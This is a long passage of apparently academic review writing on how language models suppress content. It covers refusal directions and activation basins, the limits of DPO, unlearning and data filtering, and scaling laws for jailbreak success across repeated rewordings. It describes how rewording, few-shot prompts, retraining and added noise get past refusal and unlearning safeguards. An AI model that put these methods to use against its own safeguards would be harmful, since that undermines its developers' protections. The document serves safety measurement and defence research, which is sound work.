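There is more than one refusal direction, however. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for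 both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. These results are consistent with a broad refusal region that a model can enter from several sides, but also with a simple threshold in a later layer.

Finlayson and colleagues looked for such a region in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They mapped how the layers stretched the space along the refusal direction and one random direction at each token of the model's response. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its activations lay in one basin, and many tokens had a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, its activations lay in the refusal basin, and the shallower basin was on the side of compliance.

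They then returned to the question about the sky and moved only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations of later tokens, which were not moved, also tended to fall in that basin.

This demonstration is striking, but it consists of a few illustrated responses. Finlayson and colleagues do not report how often the move works across many questions, or whether a slightly smaller push that stops short of the barrier fails. The later tokens also have a simpler explanation. Once a response opens with a refusal, those words become part of the model's input for the next ones, so it could continue refusing without any basin in its layers.

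In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) proposes that basins can form across the tokens of a response. Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes answered the same prompt correctly and sometimes made something up. Replacing one activation in a correct response with the corresponding one from a false response made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials. The opposite replacement corrected a false answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that false answers occupy a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. But each figure comes from 24 trials, and the model answered correctly in only 10.4% of fresh attempts without any replacement. Disturbing a correct response may just have returned the model to its usual error rate.

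### A quantitative test with languages

Finlayson and colleagues have much stronger evidence of basins for languages. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations on Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as directions. The three languages lay in separate basins, and the English basin had the largest area.

If a push works by moving an activation into another basin, a push that is too weak or too strong should fail, and the best push should end at the bottom of the target basin. The researchers located that point separately for each activation, using only the speed measurements and not the model's output. They compared this method with a fixed push in the English-to-Chinese direction, both at its original strength and after tuning the strength on 1,000 examples. The table shows how often the model's top next-token prediction was Chinese,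 over 10,000 tokens from each source.

| Strength of the push | English Wikipedia | Other English web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| To the bottom of the valley | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Chosen by checking the output | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The valley method did better than the tuned push by one percentage point on Wikipedia and three on other text. Both differences are statistically significant, which shows that the measured geometry contains useful information about what the model will do. Basins may not be the only explanation, because the comparison included no other method of adjusting the strength for each token, and such a method might have done equally well.

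### Associative memory without an energy function

A transformer's weights lack the symmetry that Hopfield's energy function requires, but under the definition Pham defends, an associative memory needs only basins of attraction, not an energy function. Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) explain how ordinary training can produce these basins in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*.

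In a network of +1/−1 units, whose couplings need not be symmetric, a unit's margin is its local field multiplied by its correct value. A positive margin means the field has the right sign. Suppose every unit in a stored pattern has a margin of at least κ, and no coupling exceeds w in magnitude. Flipping k units then changes any unit's field by at most 2kw. If k is less than κ/(2w), every field keeps the right sign, and one round of updates restores the whole pattern. With κ = 1 and w = 0.01, the network corrects any cue with fewer than 50 wrong units.

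Training a network to predict each unit from the others tends to widen these margins. For each stored pattern, the change in the coupling between units i and j is proportional to

ξᵢ ξⱼ (1 − tanh M),

where M is unit i's current margin. The product ξᵢξⱼ is Hopfield's storage rule. The factor in parentheses is 0.54 at a margin of 0.5 but only 0.005 at a margin of 3, so training concentrates on the units that the network stores least securely.

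Pham and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds in language diffusion models with 24 to 384 million parameters. They corrupted some words in a sentence and measured how many the model restored. Models trained on little text restored their training sentences perfectly but altered unseen ones beyond recognition. With enough training text, models restored both kinds of sentence at the same rate, though larger models needed more text to reach that point. The basins around training sentences shrank as the amount of training text grew, similar to how basins shrink in a Hopfield network at higher load. Pham also estimated basin volumes in image diffusion models and found that basins around memorized training images shrank as the number of images increased.

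Pham and colleagues point out that high recovery doesn't by itself prove that an unseen sentence has a basin, since a model may predict the missing words from the rest. When the models failed to restore a word, they usually chose another that fit, so the "attractor" may be a flat area containing many equivalent sentences. The recovery test also starts near the target sentence, so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to reach that sentence from random noise.

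Unlike a diffusion model, an ordinary chatbot can't revise words it has already written, so any correction has to happen in its activations, during the single pass through the layers that produces each token.

### From basins to prompts

The activation experiments support the local claim that, in several families of language models, later layers reduce the effect of moderate disturbances to an activation. They do not establish how many prompts lead into any basin.

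It is hard to estimate a basin's volume from its width along a circle, partly because a circle is a very thin slice through the space. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions. A basin that extended 60° from its center in every direction would contain about one in 10²⁵⁸ directions, and one that extended 50° would contain about one in 10⁴⁷⁶. A 10° error in this angle therefore changes the estimated volume by a factor of around 10²¹⁸, and the width may also differ greatly between directions. Janiak and colleagues likewise note that they have only indirect evidence about the size of their stable regions.

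Even an exact volume would not give the number of prompts, because activations from prompts are not evenly distributed. In the examples that Finlayson and colleagues mapped, the basins of natural activations clustered in one hemisphere. A region with a negligible share of all directions could contain a large share of the activations from real prompts, and a much larger region might contain none.

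A behavior probably corresponds to more than one basin. The barriers appeared between randomly chosen natural activations, so two prompts that produce the same behavior may well lie in different basins. Counting the prompts that produce a behavior would mean adding up those in all of its basins.

Error correction can also make suppression more reliable. If the refusal basin in Llama 3 8B Instruct is typical, refusal training makes refusal stable as well as weakening the path to an answer. A harmful request whose activation lies well inside the basin should then stay there after a small rewording. Only a rewording that moves the activation over the barrier would succeed, and the model might then comply as reliably as it had refused. Basins could therefore make successful rewordings common or rare, depending on where real prompts fall relative to the barrier. The success rates of reworded requests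 are better evidence of which is the case than the shape of the basins is.

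## Knowledge trained away and knowledge never learned

A developer can try to keep content out of a model's answers by training the model to prefer other answers, making it unlearn the content, or removing the content from the training data. If prompts can retrieve only what a model has stored, no prompt should retrieve content that was removed from the training data. After preference training or unlearning, prompts should retrieve the content only if it survives in the weights. Researchers have looked for surviving content by inspecting the weights, rewording prompts, and training the models again.

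### Toxic text after preference training

Preference training adjusts a model's weights to make the better of two responses to a prompt more likely and the worse one less likely. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic, then compared the model's weights before and after.

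They treated each feed-forward layer as a sum of contributions from its units:

output = Σᵢ mᵢ**v**ᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(**k**ᵢ·**x**).

Unit i compares the residual stream **x** with its own key vector **k**ᵢ. The function σ turns the match into a strength mᵢ, and the unit adds its value vector **v**ᵢ to the stream at that strength. The key and value vectors are weights, so they are the same for every prompt.

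To find the units that promote toxic text, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's last-layer activations. They picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's. Many of these vectors raised the scores of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

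DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. Tiny changes across many layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which made it match the toxic key vectors less closely. In a Hopfield network, this would correspond to leaving the memory at full strength and moving the cue away from it.

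Lee and colleagues then multiplied seven of the toxic key vectors by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The capacity for toxic text was therefore still in the weights. But users can't rescale weights with a prompt, and the change may have overpowered the effect of DPO instead of reversing it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the toxic units explain only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. They ran the original model with its 256 most toxic units set to their strengths after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

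The rest of the drop in toxicity came from small shifts across all the feed-forward units. After DPO, slightly more than half of the units pushed the residual stream less toward toxicity, and the others pushed it more. Some units in the first group promoted toxic words and became weaker, while others opposed toxic words and became stronger. When the researchers copied the new strengths of all the units in that group into the original model, toxicity fell about as far as under DPO, and further in two of the four models. They also matched or beat DPO without training by changing the strengths of 55% of the units by 1% each.

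The value vectors barely changed in these models either, so the disagreement is about how the suppression works, not whether the content remains. The mechanism affects how the suppression is likely to fail. If DPO only steered around a few units, a prompt would have to reactivate those units to bring back toxic text. If DPO works by adding up thousands of small effects, anything that reduces the total enough could bring it back, much as a little extra support could restore a suppressed answer in the made-up example about Italy. Yang and colleagues suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the model might be enough, but they did not search for prompts that cause them.

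### What counts as unlearning

Machine unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a person asks a company to delete their data. The ideal result is the model the company would have gotten by training without those examples. For language models, the term now often means removing a dangerous body of knowledge while preserving everything else.

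Most methods use some text to forget and some to retain. Gradient difference trains the model to minimize

L = −L(forget) + αL(retain),

where L measures how badly the model predicts each kind of text and α sets the importance of the retained text. The model gets worse at the first kind and stays good at the second. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead. It trains the model so that dangerous text produces activations in a random direction at certain layers, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before.

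Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. Suppose a model should forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct year, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterward. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, nobody could work out the year from the new weights, even with unlimited effort. This is stricter than Dingeto's criterion for erasure, which considers only what inputs can recover.

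### Rewording and retraining

Simple changes to the prompt can bring back some of what a model has supposedly unlearned. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another method, LLMU, and found that rewording a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy more than tenfold. An increase that large is possible only if accuracy started below 10%, which is worse than guessing on a four-option test. On such a test, part of the improvement could come from the model choosing valid answers again rather than recalling facts.

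*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that emphasizing keywords in a prompt can revive forgotten knowledge. The methods that prevented this tended to damage the model's other abilities because they disrupted its processing of the whole prompt.

A model that fails to answer prompts may still have the knowledge, so Deeb and Roger trained the models again. Retraining on the same facts they tested would have taught those facts again, so they collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, retrained it on 628, and tested it on 157 others. If the retrained model knew the 157, it must have kept them in its weights.

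They measured success with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method tested, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Pure guessing would score 25%, a recovery rate of 31%. After subtracting 25 points from both scores to account for guessing, the model would have recovered about 83% of its knowledge.

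The result was different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger taught it random birthdays for invented people, then made it unlearn them. Recovery stayed high after RMU but fell below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. This was only one dataset, but it suggests tests with invented facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

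The researchers also checked that retraining can expose hidden facts, using a model certain to contain them. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then hid some birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. But a method that hid every fact in a different part of the model might still pass the test, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest.

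Doshi and Stickland found that training an unlearned model on unrelated data restored almost all of the lost performance. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents could undo the unlearning by accident.

### Why relearning does not count routes

Retraining changes the weights, so the model that outputs the fact afterward is not the one users had been prompting. No input retrieved the half-strength Hopfield memory until other memories were removed. A language model could likewise store a fact that no prompt retrieves, then output it in response to thousands of prompts after a little training. In another model, thousands of prompts might already have retrieved the fact before retraining. Retraining would produce a high recovery rate in both cases.

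In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) came close to separating stored knowledge from the routes that retrieve it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions were almost identical. On ordinary text, the bilingual model behaved as if it had never seen Korean.

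When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. Two models can therefore respond to prompts in the same way but store very different things.

The researchers compared predictions only on ordinary text, so an unusual prompt might still have brought out some Korean. The bilingual model's faster learning also doesn't show whether it kept Korean words or only some internal structure that made Korean easier to learn. Deeb and Roger's test is more specific, because retraining on the dates of some events cannot teach a model the dates of unrelated ones.

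### Knowledge filtered out before training

The cleanest way to keep a model from storing knowledge is to remove that knowledge from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself.

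They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first searched every document for terms from relevant scientific papers. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small language model trained to recognize the dangerous topics. A stricter version skipped this second check and removed every document the word search flagged, 8 to 9% of the total. The full filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

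Filtering had no visible effect on the models' general knowledge. On the biology questions, the filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better when they saw all the options together, but this may reflect clues in the options rather than knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remained. Directly manipulating the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores on separately rated answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this increase also came from such clues.

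The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the same training taught the filtered models nothing new about the dangerous topics.

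O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think the harder part for an attacker would be obtaining good training data, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create. A successful attacker would be teaching the model the material for the first time, so the attack would not show that the model had already stored it.

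Filtering provided no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defenses withstood further training combined with a summary in the prompt. A prompt that supplies the answer can produce the unwanted behavior without retrieving anything from the weights, so finding such a prompt is not evidence that the weights store the behavior. Such a prompt still matters for safety if the model can search the web, although an attacker with the same search tool could read the page directly.

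Filtering training data seems to work less well for general tendencies than for precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt with further training, and examples in the prompt could still make them misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise facts from a few documents. A model can probably assemble an insult from ordinary words, but it can't work out the result of an obscure experiment that way. If a model can construct a behavior from its other knowledge, some inputs may still produce that behavior even when the model has stored no examples of it.

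### Weights that developers can delete

Filters also make mistakes. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used finds 98% of the targeted documents at one setting, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless, according to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The paper instead proposes letting the model learn the unwanted material, but only in weights that a developer can later delete.

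In a Hopfield network, anyone who knows a pattern can subtract it exactly. Nobody knows how to do this for biology in a trained transformer, so Shilov and colleagues arranged the separation in advance. In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They then trained the model on Wikipedia, with different rules for different articles:

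- Articles labeled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
- Some of the other articles passed through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles, which might contain some unlabeled biology, could change any of the weights.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They then trained the model on biology again and counted the steps until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did. Each step used 260,000 tokens of biology text.

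| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to regain it | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models show roughly how long it takes to learn biology with little or no earlier exposure. The RMU model needed only a seventh of the time that the more strictly filtered model did, so it must have kept much of what it had learned.

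The reserved weights also absorbed unlabeled biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect more precisely in smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the material to remove. In one case, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled, yet after the deletion the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained on fewer than one million tokens of it. The proportion of Spanish that leaked into the other weights was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. Reserving weights also slowed the Wikipedia model's learning of other subjects by about 5 to 6%. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a user could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

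### Copying a suppressed model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues used their finding about Korean to make ordinary unlearning more durable. They first suppressed the unwanted content with an existing method, then used distillation, training a new model with random initial weights to copy the suppressed one. The new model learned the useful behavior but relearned the unwanted content much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

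Distillation transfers only what the suppressed model outputs on the text used for copying. If very few ordinary prompts retrieve the suppressed content, distillation can therefore come close to erasing it, because the new model is never trained on it. By the same reasoning, content that still appears often enough would pass to the new model. This is consistent with an experiment in which researchers tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. The suppressed model that gave the weakest result after distillation had still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems beforehand, compared with 1.3% for a better method. It had also lost more of its useful arithmetic, so the remaining answers may not be the only reason for the weak result.

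Training a complete copy is expensive. A cheaper version damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ(damaged) = (1 − α)θ(suppressed) + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α controls the amount of damage. At α = 0 nothing changes, while α = β = 1 gives a completely new starting point. More damage made relearning slower but required more computing power for the repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing cost.

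Those results come from small models built for the experiment. In Gemma 2 2B, the method also slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5%. Some other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers think more training during the repair would help, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in pretraining.

### Forgetting within a conversation

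Suppression can also occur without any change to the weights. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) distinguishes the loss of knowledge during training from competition among related items in a single prompt. This competition resembles retrieval-induced forgetting in people, in which practicing "orange" makes "banana" harder to recall. *Temporarily Unavailable* (2019) reports that this forgetting does not depend on whether practice makes the practiced items easier to recall, which adds to the evidence that inhibition causes it.

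Li and Wang (2026), in *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, found a similar effect in two versions of Qwen 2.5. After the model elaborated on one of several related items in the conversation, its recall of the others dropped by 11 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter version and by 25 points in the 72-billion-parameter version.

Listing every item by name after the elaboration reversed the loss almost completely in both versions. Giving the same list before the elaboration recovered half as much in the smaller version and made recall slightly worse in the larger one.

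The list did not make the original items easier to reach. In the later layers, attention to their original positions in the conversation fell to 0.42 times its usual level, even though recall had recovered. Stopping the model from attending to the elaboration made recall worse. Li and Wang conclude that the model uses the list as a fresh copy of the items while the originals stay suppressed. Someone testing an unlearned model could similarly mistake a copy from earlier in the conversation for knowledge in the weights.

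## Refusal under repeated rewording

Refusal training makes certain answers rare but is not designed to remove the knowledge behind them. To measure how well it works, researchers can reword a forbidden request many times and record how often the model answers. That rate estimates the share of jailbreaks, or prompts that get past refusal, among all rewordings generated the same way.

Whether a model refuses a request can depend heavily on the wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) put 647 requests to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, in three wordings that ranged from indirect to blunt, with eight attempts at each. The model answered 52.6% of the requests at least once in the indirect wording, 11.0% in the intermediate one and 1.9% in the blunt one. The indirect wording might have made a request milder, so graders compared each answer with the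 original request. The model refused 344 requests in the blunt wording but answered them in a softer one, and for 86% of these, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

The 52.6% figure doesn't show what would happen with more attempts. If every request had a 9% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about 53% would succeed within eight attempts and nearly all would succeed within 1,000. But if about 53% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the figure would still be about 53% after 1,000 attempts.

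### From one attempt to many

Suppose a request succeeds on a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 1%, this chance is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this law against data on 159 harmful requests to several commercial models. Individual requests followed it, but the average success rate across requests rose much more slowly because p varies between requests. The table shows a made-up case with four equally common kinds of request.

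| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Average of the four | If every request had the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 68% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% | 91% | nearly 100% |

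After the first few attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly 25 percentage points to the average, because one more kind of request becomes likely to succeed at least once. If every request had the same p of 2.8%, the average would reach 94% after only 100 attempts.

If requests vary continuously in difficulty, the slow rise can become a power law, in which the share of requests that still fail after N attempts is proportional to N⁻ᵃ for some fixed exponent a. The requests that still fail are mostly those with p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, below about 1/N. If the fraction of requests below any small value of p is proportional to pᵃ, the fraction that still fail is roughly proportional to (1/N)ᵃ. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this distribution near p = 0 produces a power law and that, under mild conditions, no other distribution does.

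The result also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the data, with an average success rate that rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no tail of extremely hard requests slowed the rise.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a way to extrapolate. They assume that p follows a beta distribution across requests, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The expected share of requests that still fail after N attempts is then

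Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N)] ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · N⁻ᵃ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, the success rate is 9% after one attempt, 41% after ten, 74% after 100 and 89% after 1,000. At large N, ten times as many attempts reduce the failures by a factor of only 2.5. Feng and colleagues remark that a small a means risk grows rapidly with more attempts, but their formula implies the opposite.

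Using each request's observed success rate as its true p underestimates the risk, because a request that fails all 100 tests gets a p of zero. If its true p is 0.5%, it has a 61% chance of failing all 100 tests but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 159 requests, using three automated methods of altering prompts, two models and two automated judges. Their method used 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious alternative. In one case the true rate was 92.6%. Their method predicted 89.4%, and the alternative predicted 77.2%.

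The most effective attack on a model can also depend on the number of attempts. Random surface changes to the text succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini less often on the first attempt than prompts from a specially trained model, but more often within 15 attempts. A safety test that allows only one attempt can therefore rank the attacks in the wrong order.

### Unsafe answers as basins in a spin glass

Feng and colleagues' formula describes the curve but doesn't explain where the spread of difficulties comes from. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) offers a physical explanation based on basins. In that paper, N is the number of answers sampled from the model, not the number of rewordings.

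Their starting point is a statistical result. Let P be the probability that a single answer to a given request is safe. The probability that N answers are all safe is the average of Pᴺ over the requests. For large N, this depends on the safest requests. Write the highest possible value of P as e^(−μ). If the number of requests thins out toward that value as a power law with exponent ν, the probability that every answer is safe is proportional to

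e^(−μN) · N^(−ν).

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a 1% chance of an unsafe answer, μ is about 0.01 and the exponential factor dominates after roughly 100 answers. With ν = 0.5, going from 100 answers to 1,000 reduces the probability that all are safe by a factor of about 3 if μ is zero and about 26,000 if μ is 0.01.

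Halder and colleagues found that attack success grew slowly, at a polynomial rate, when they sent ordinary harmful requests to Llama and OLMo models. The growth became exponential when they added text optimized to weaken refusal. For a stronger OpenAI model, growth stayed close to polynomial even with such text.

They then built a simplified model of text generation that produces both laws. It is a spin glass, a magnet with disordered interactions and a close relative of Hopfield's network. An answer is a string of units σᵢ, each +1 or −1, and its energy is

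H(σ) = −Σ J(group) × (product of the σᵢ in that group),

where the sum runs over groups of units and the prompt determines the random couplings J. Low-energy answers are the most likely. At low temperatures, the likely answers fall into separate basins, and the theory labels some of the largest basins unsafe. The added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers toward the centers of the unsafe basins. A weak field leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, which gives the power law. A strong field leaves an appreciable unsafe probability for every request, which gives exponential growth.

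These basins are sets of answers, while a basin in Hopfield's network is a set of cues, so we can't use their size to count the prompts that defeat refusal. The statistical result depends only on the distribution of P, so it holds even without basins. Either kind of growth in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model has basins.

### A barrier for each request and rewording

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposes a model that deals directly with changes to the input. Each request has a fixed barrier A, and each altered version of it adds a random barrier B. The chance that one answer is unsafe is

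p = e^(−A − B/T), up to a maximum of 1,

where T is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. With A = 2 and T = 1, an alteration with B = 1 succeeds 5% of the time, and one with B = 3 succeeds 0.7% of the time. Five numbers describe a whole set of requests: the average and spread of A, the average and spread of a parameter that sets the typical size of B, and the correlation between A and that parameter.

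Trying several alterations of a prompt can have a better chance of success than sampling the same number of answers to one alteration. Suppose half of all alterations succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. Ten different alterations, with one answer each, have a 40% chance of at least one success. Ten answers to a single alteration have only a 33% chance, because that alteration may be one that never works. A test that samples many answers to a few prompts can therefore underestimate the chance of success with the same number of different prompts.

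In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's average success rate roughly follows a bell curve across requests. This allows for fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs, so additional attempts become more and more effective at eliminating the remaining failures. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted values put the typical request at 1.2% and about two thirds of requests between 0.2% and 7%. Averaging the basic law over this bell curve gives the following shares of requests that still fail:

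| Altered versions tried | Requests that still fail | Reduction from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | |
| 100 | 37% | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 7% | 5 times |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 17 times |

A power law would reduce the failures by the same factor in every row. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent similarly rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For the two Qwen chat models, the most extensively tested, the fit used up to 100 altered versions of each request to predict the results for 10,000 versions. Its predictions of the share still failing were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for Feng and colleagues' formula.

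The fitted barriers do not rank the models by safety, because Biroli adjusted most of the runs to suit each model. These runs added random noise to the vectors that represent the words inside the model instead of changing the words, and the amount of noise was chosen so that a typical request succeeded 1 to 5% of the time. In the smaller Qwen model, raising the noise level from 0.024 to 0.038 increased the typical success rate from 0.1% to 2.9%. However, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received the same noise before and after chat training. The judge called its answers unsafe about half the time before training and about 1% of the time afterward, so training created most of the chat model's barrier.

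The absolute rates are also unreliable measures of harm. In a human audit of one model's answers, only 14% of those flagged by the main automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The formula extrapolated well with either judge's labels. It also fitted a smaller test in which Biroli altered the text itself.

Biroli also looked for the barrier in the activations. A single direction separated safe from unsafe answers, and a readout of the altered prompt, taken before the model wrote anything, explained about 69% of the variation in how well different versions of a request worked. Success therefore depends heavily on the internal cue that a prompt produces. But the separation doesn't establish two basins, because Biroli did not test whether the layers return a disturbed activation to its own side. The best case for such basins may be diffusion language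 models. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal and compliance as two basins that the model approaches over many steps.

### The dispute over exponential growth

Biroli attributes the exponential growth to the limited number of requests in the tests. In the made-up table above, only the requests with p = 0.0001 still fail after tens of thousands of attempts. From then on, the share of failures is close to ¼ × 0.9999ᴺ, which is an exponential. Every finite set of requests has a hardest member, so its share of failures must eventually become exponential, even if the full range of possible requests would follow a different law.

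Biroli tested this explanation on random subsets of the requests. The curve became exponential earlier for smaller subsets, as the explanation predicts. If the model itself had a minimum chance of giving an unsafe answer, the number of attempts at which the curve became exponential would have leveled off as the subsets grew.

This is good evidence about Biroli's data but does not settle the case that Halder and colleagues describe. They found exponential growth with text optimized against refusal, whereas Biroli used random alterations and a model that excludes methods that build each attempt on earlier ones. Both explanations could be partly right. Optimized text may raise the success rate of even the hardest request in a test set, so that the exponential stage begins after 100 answers instead of 100,000. Researchers would have to repeat the optimized tests with many more requests to find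 out whether a minimum success rate exists beyond that set.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a different curve, relating success to the attacker's computing resources with an exponential that levels off. Several formulas can fit about equally well over the limited range of a typical test and still give different predictions for much larger numbers of attempts.

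### Forecasting rare failures before release

The hardest requests determine how long a persistent attacker will need. A developer preparing a release also has to worry about the easiest ones, because among millions of queries a few may work far better than any the developer tested.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* predicts those few from the best-performing queries in a small test. The method converts each query's success probability p into a score,

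ψ = −log(−log p),

and assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above ψ falls in a straight line. It fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the number of queries expected in use.

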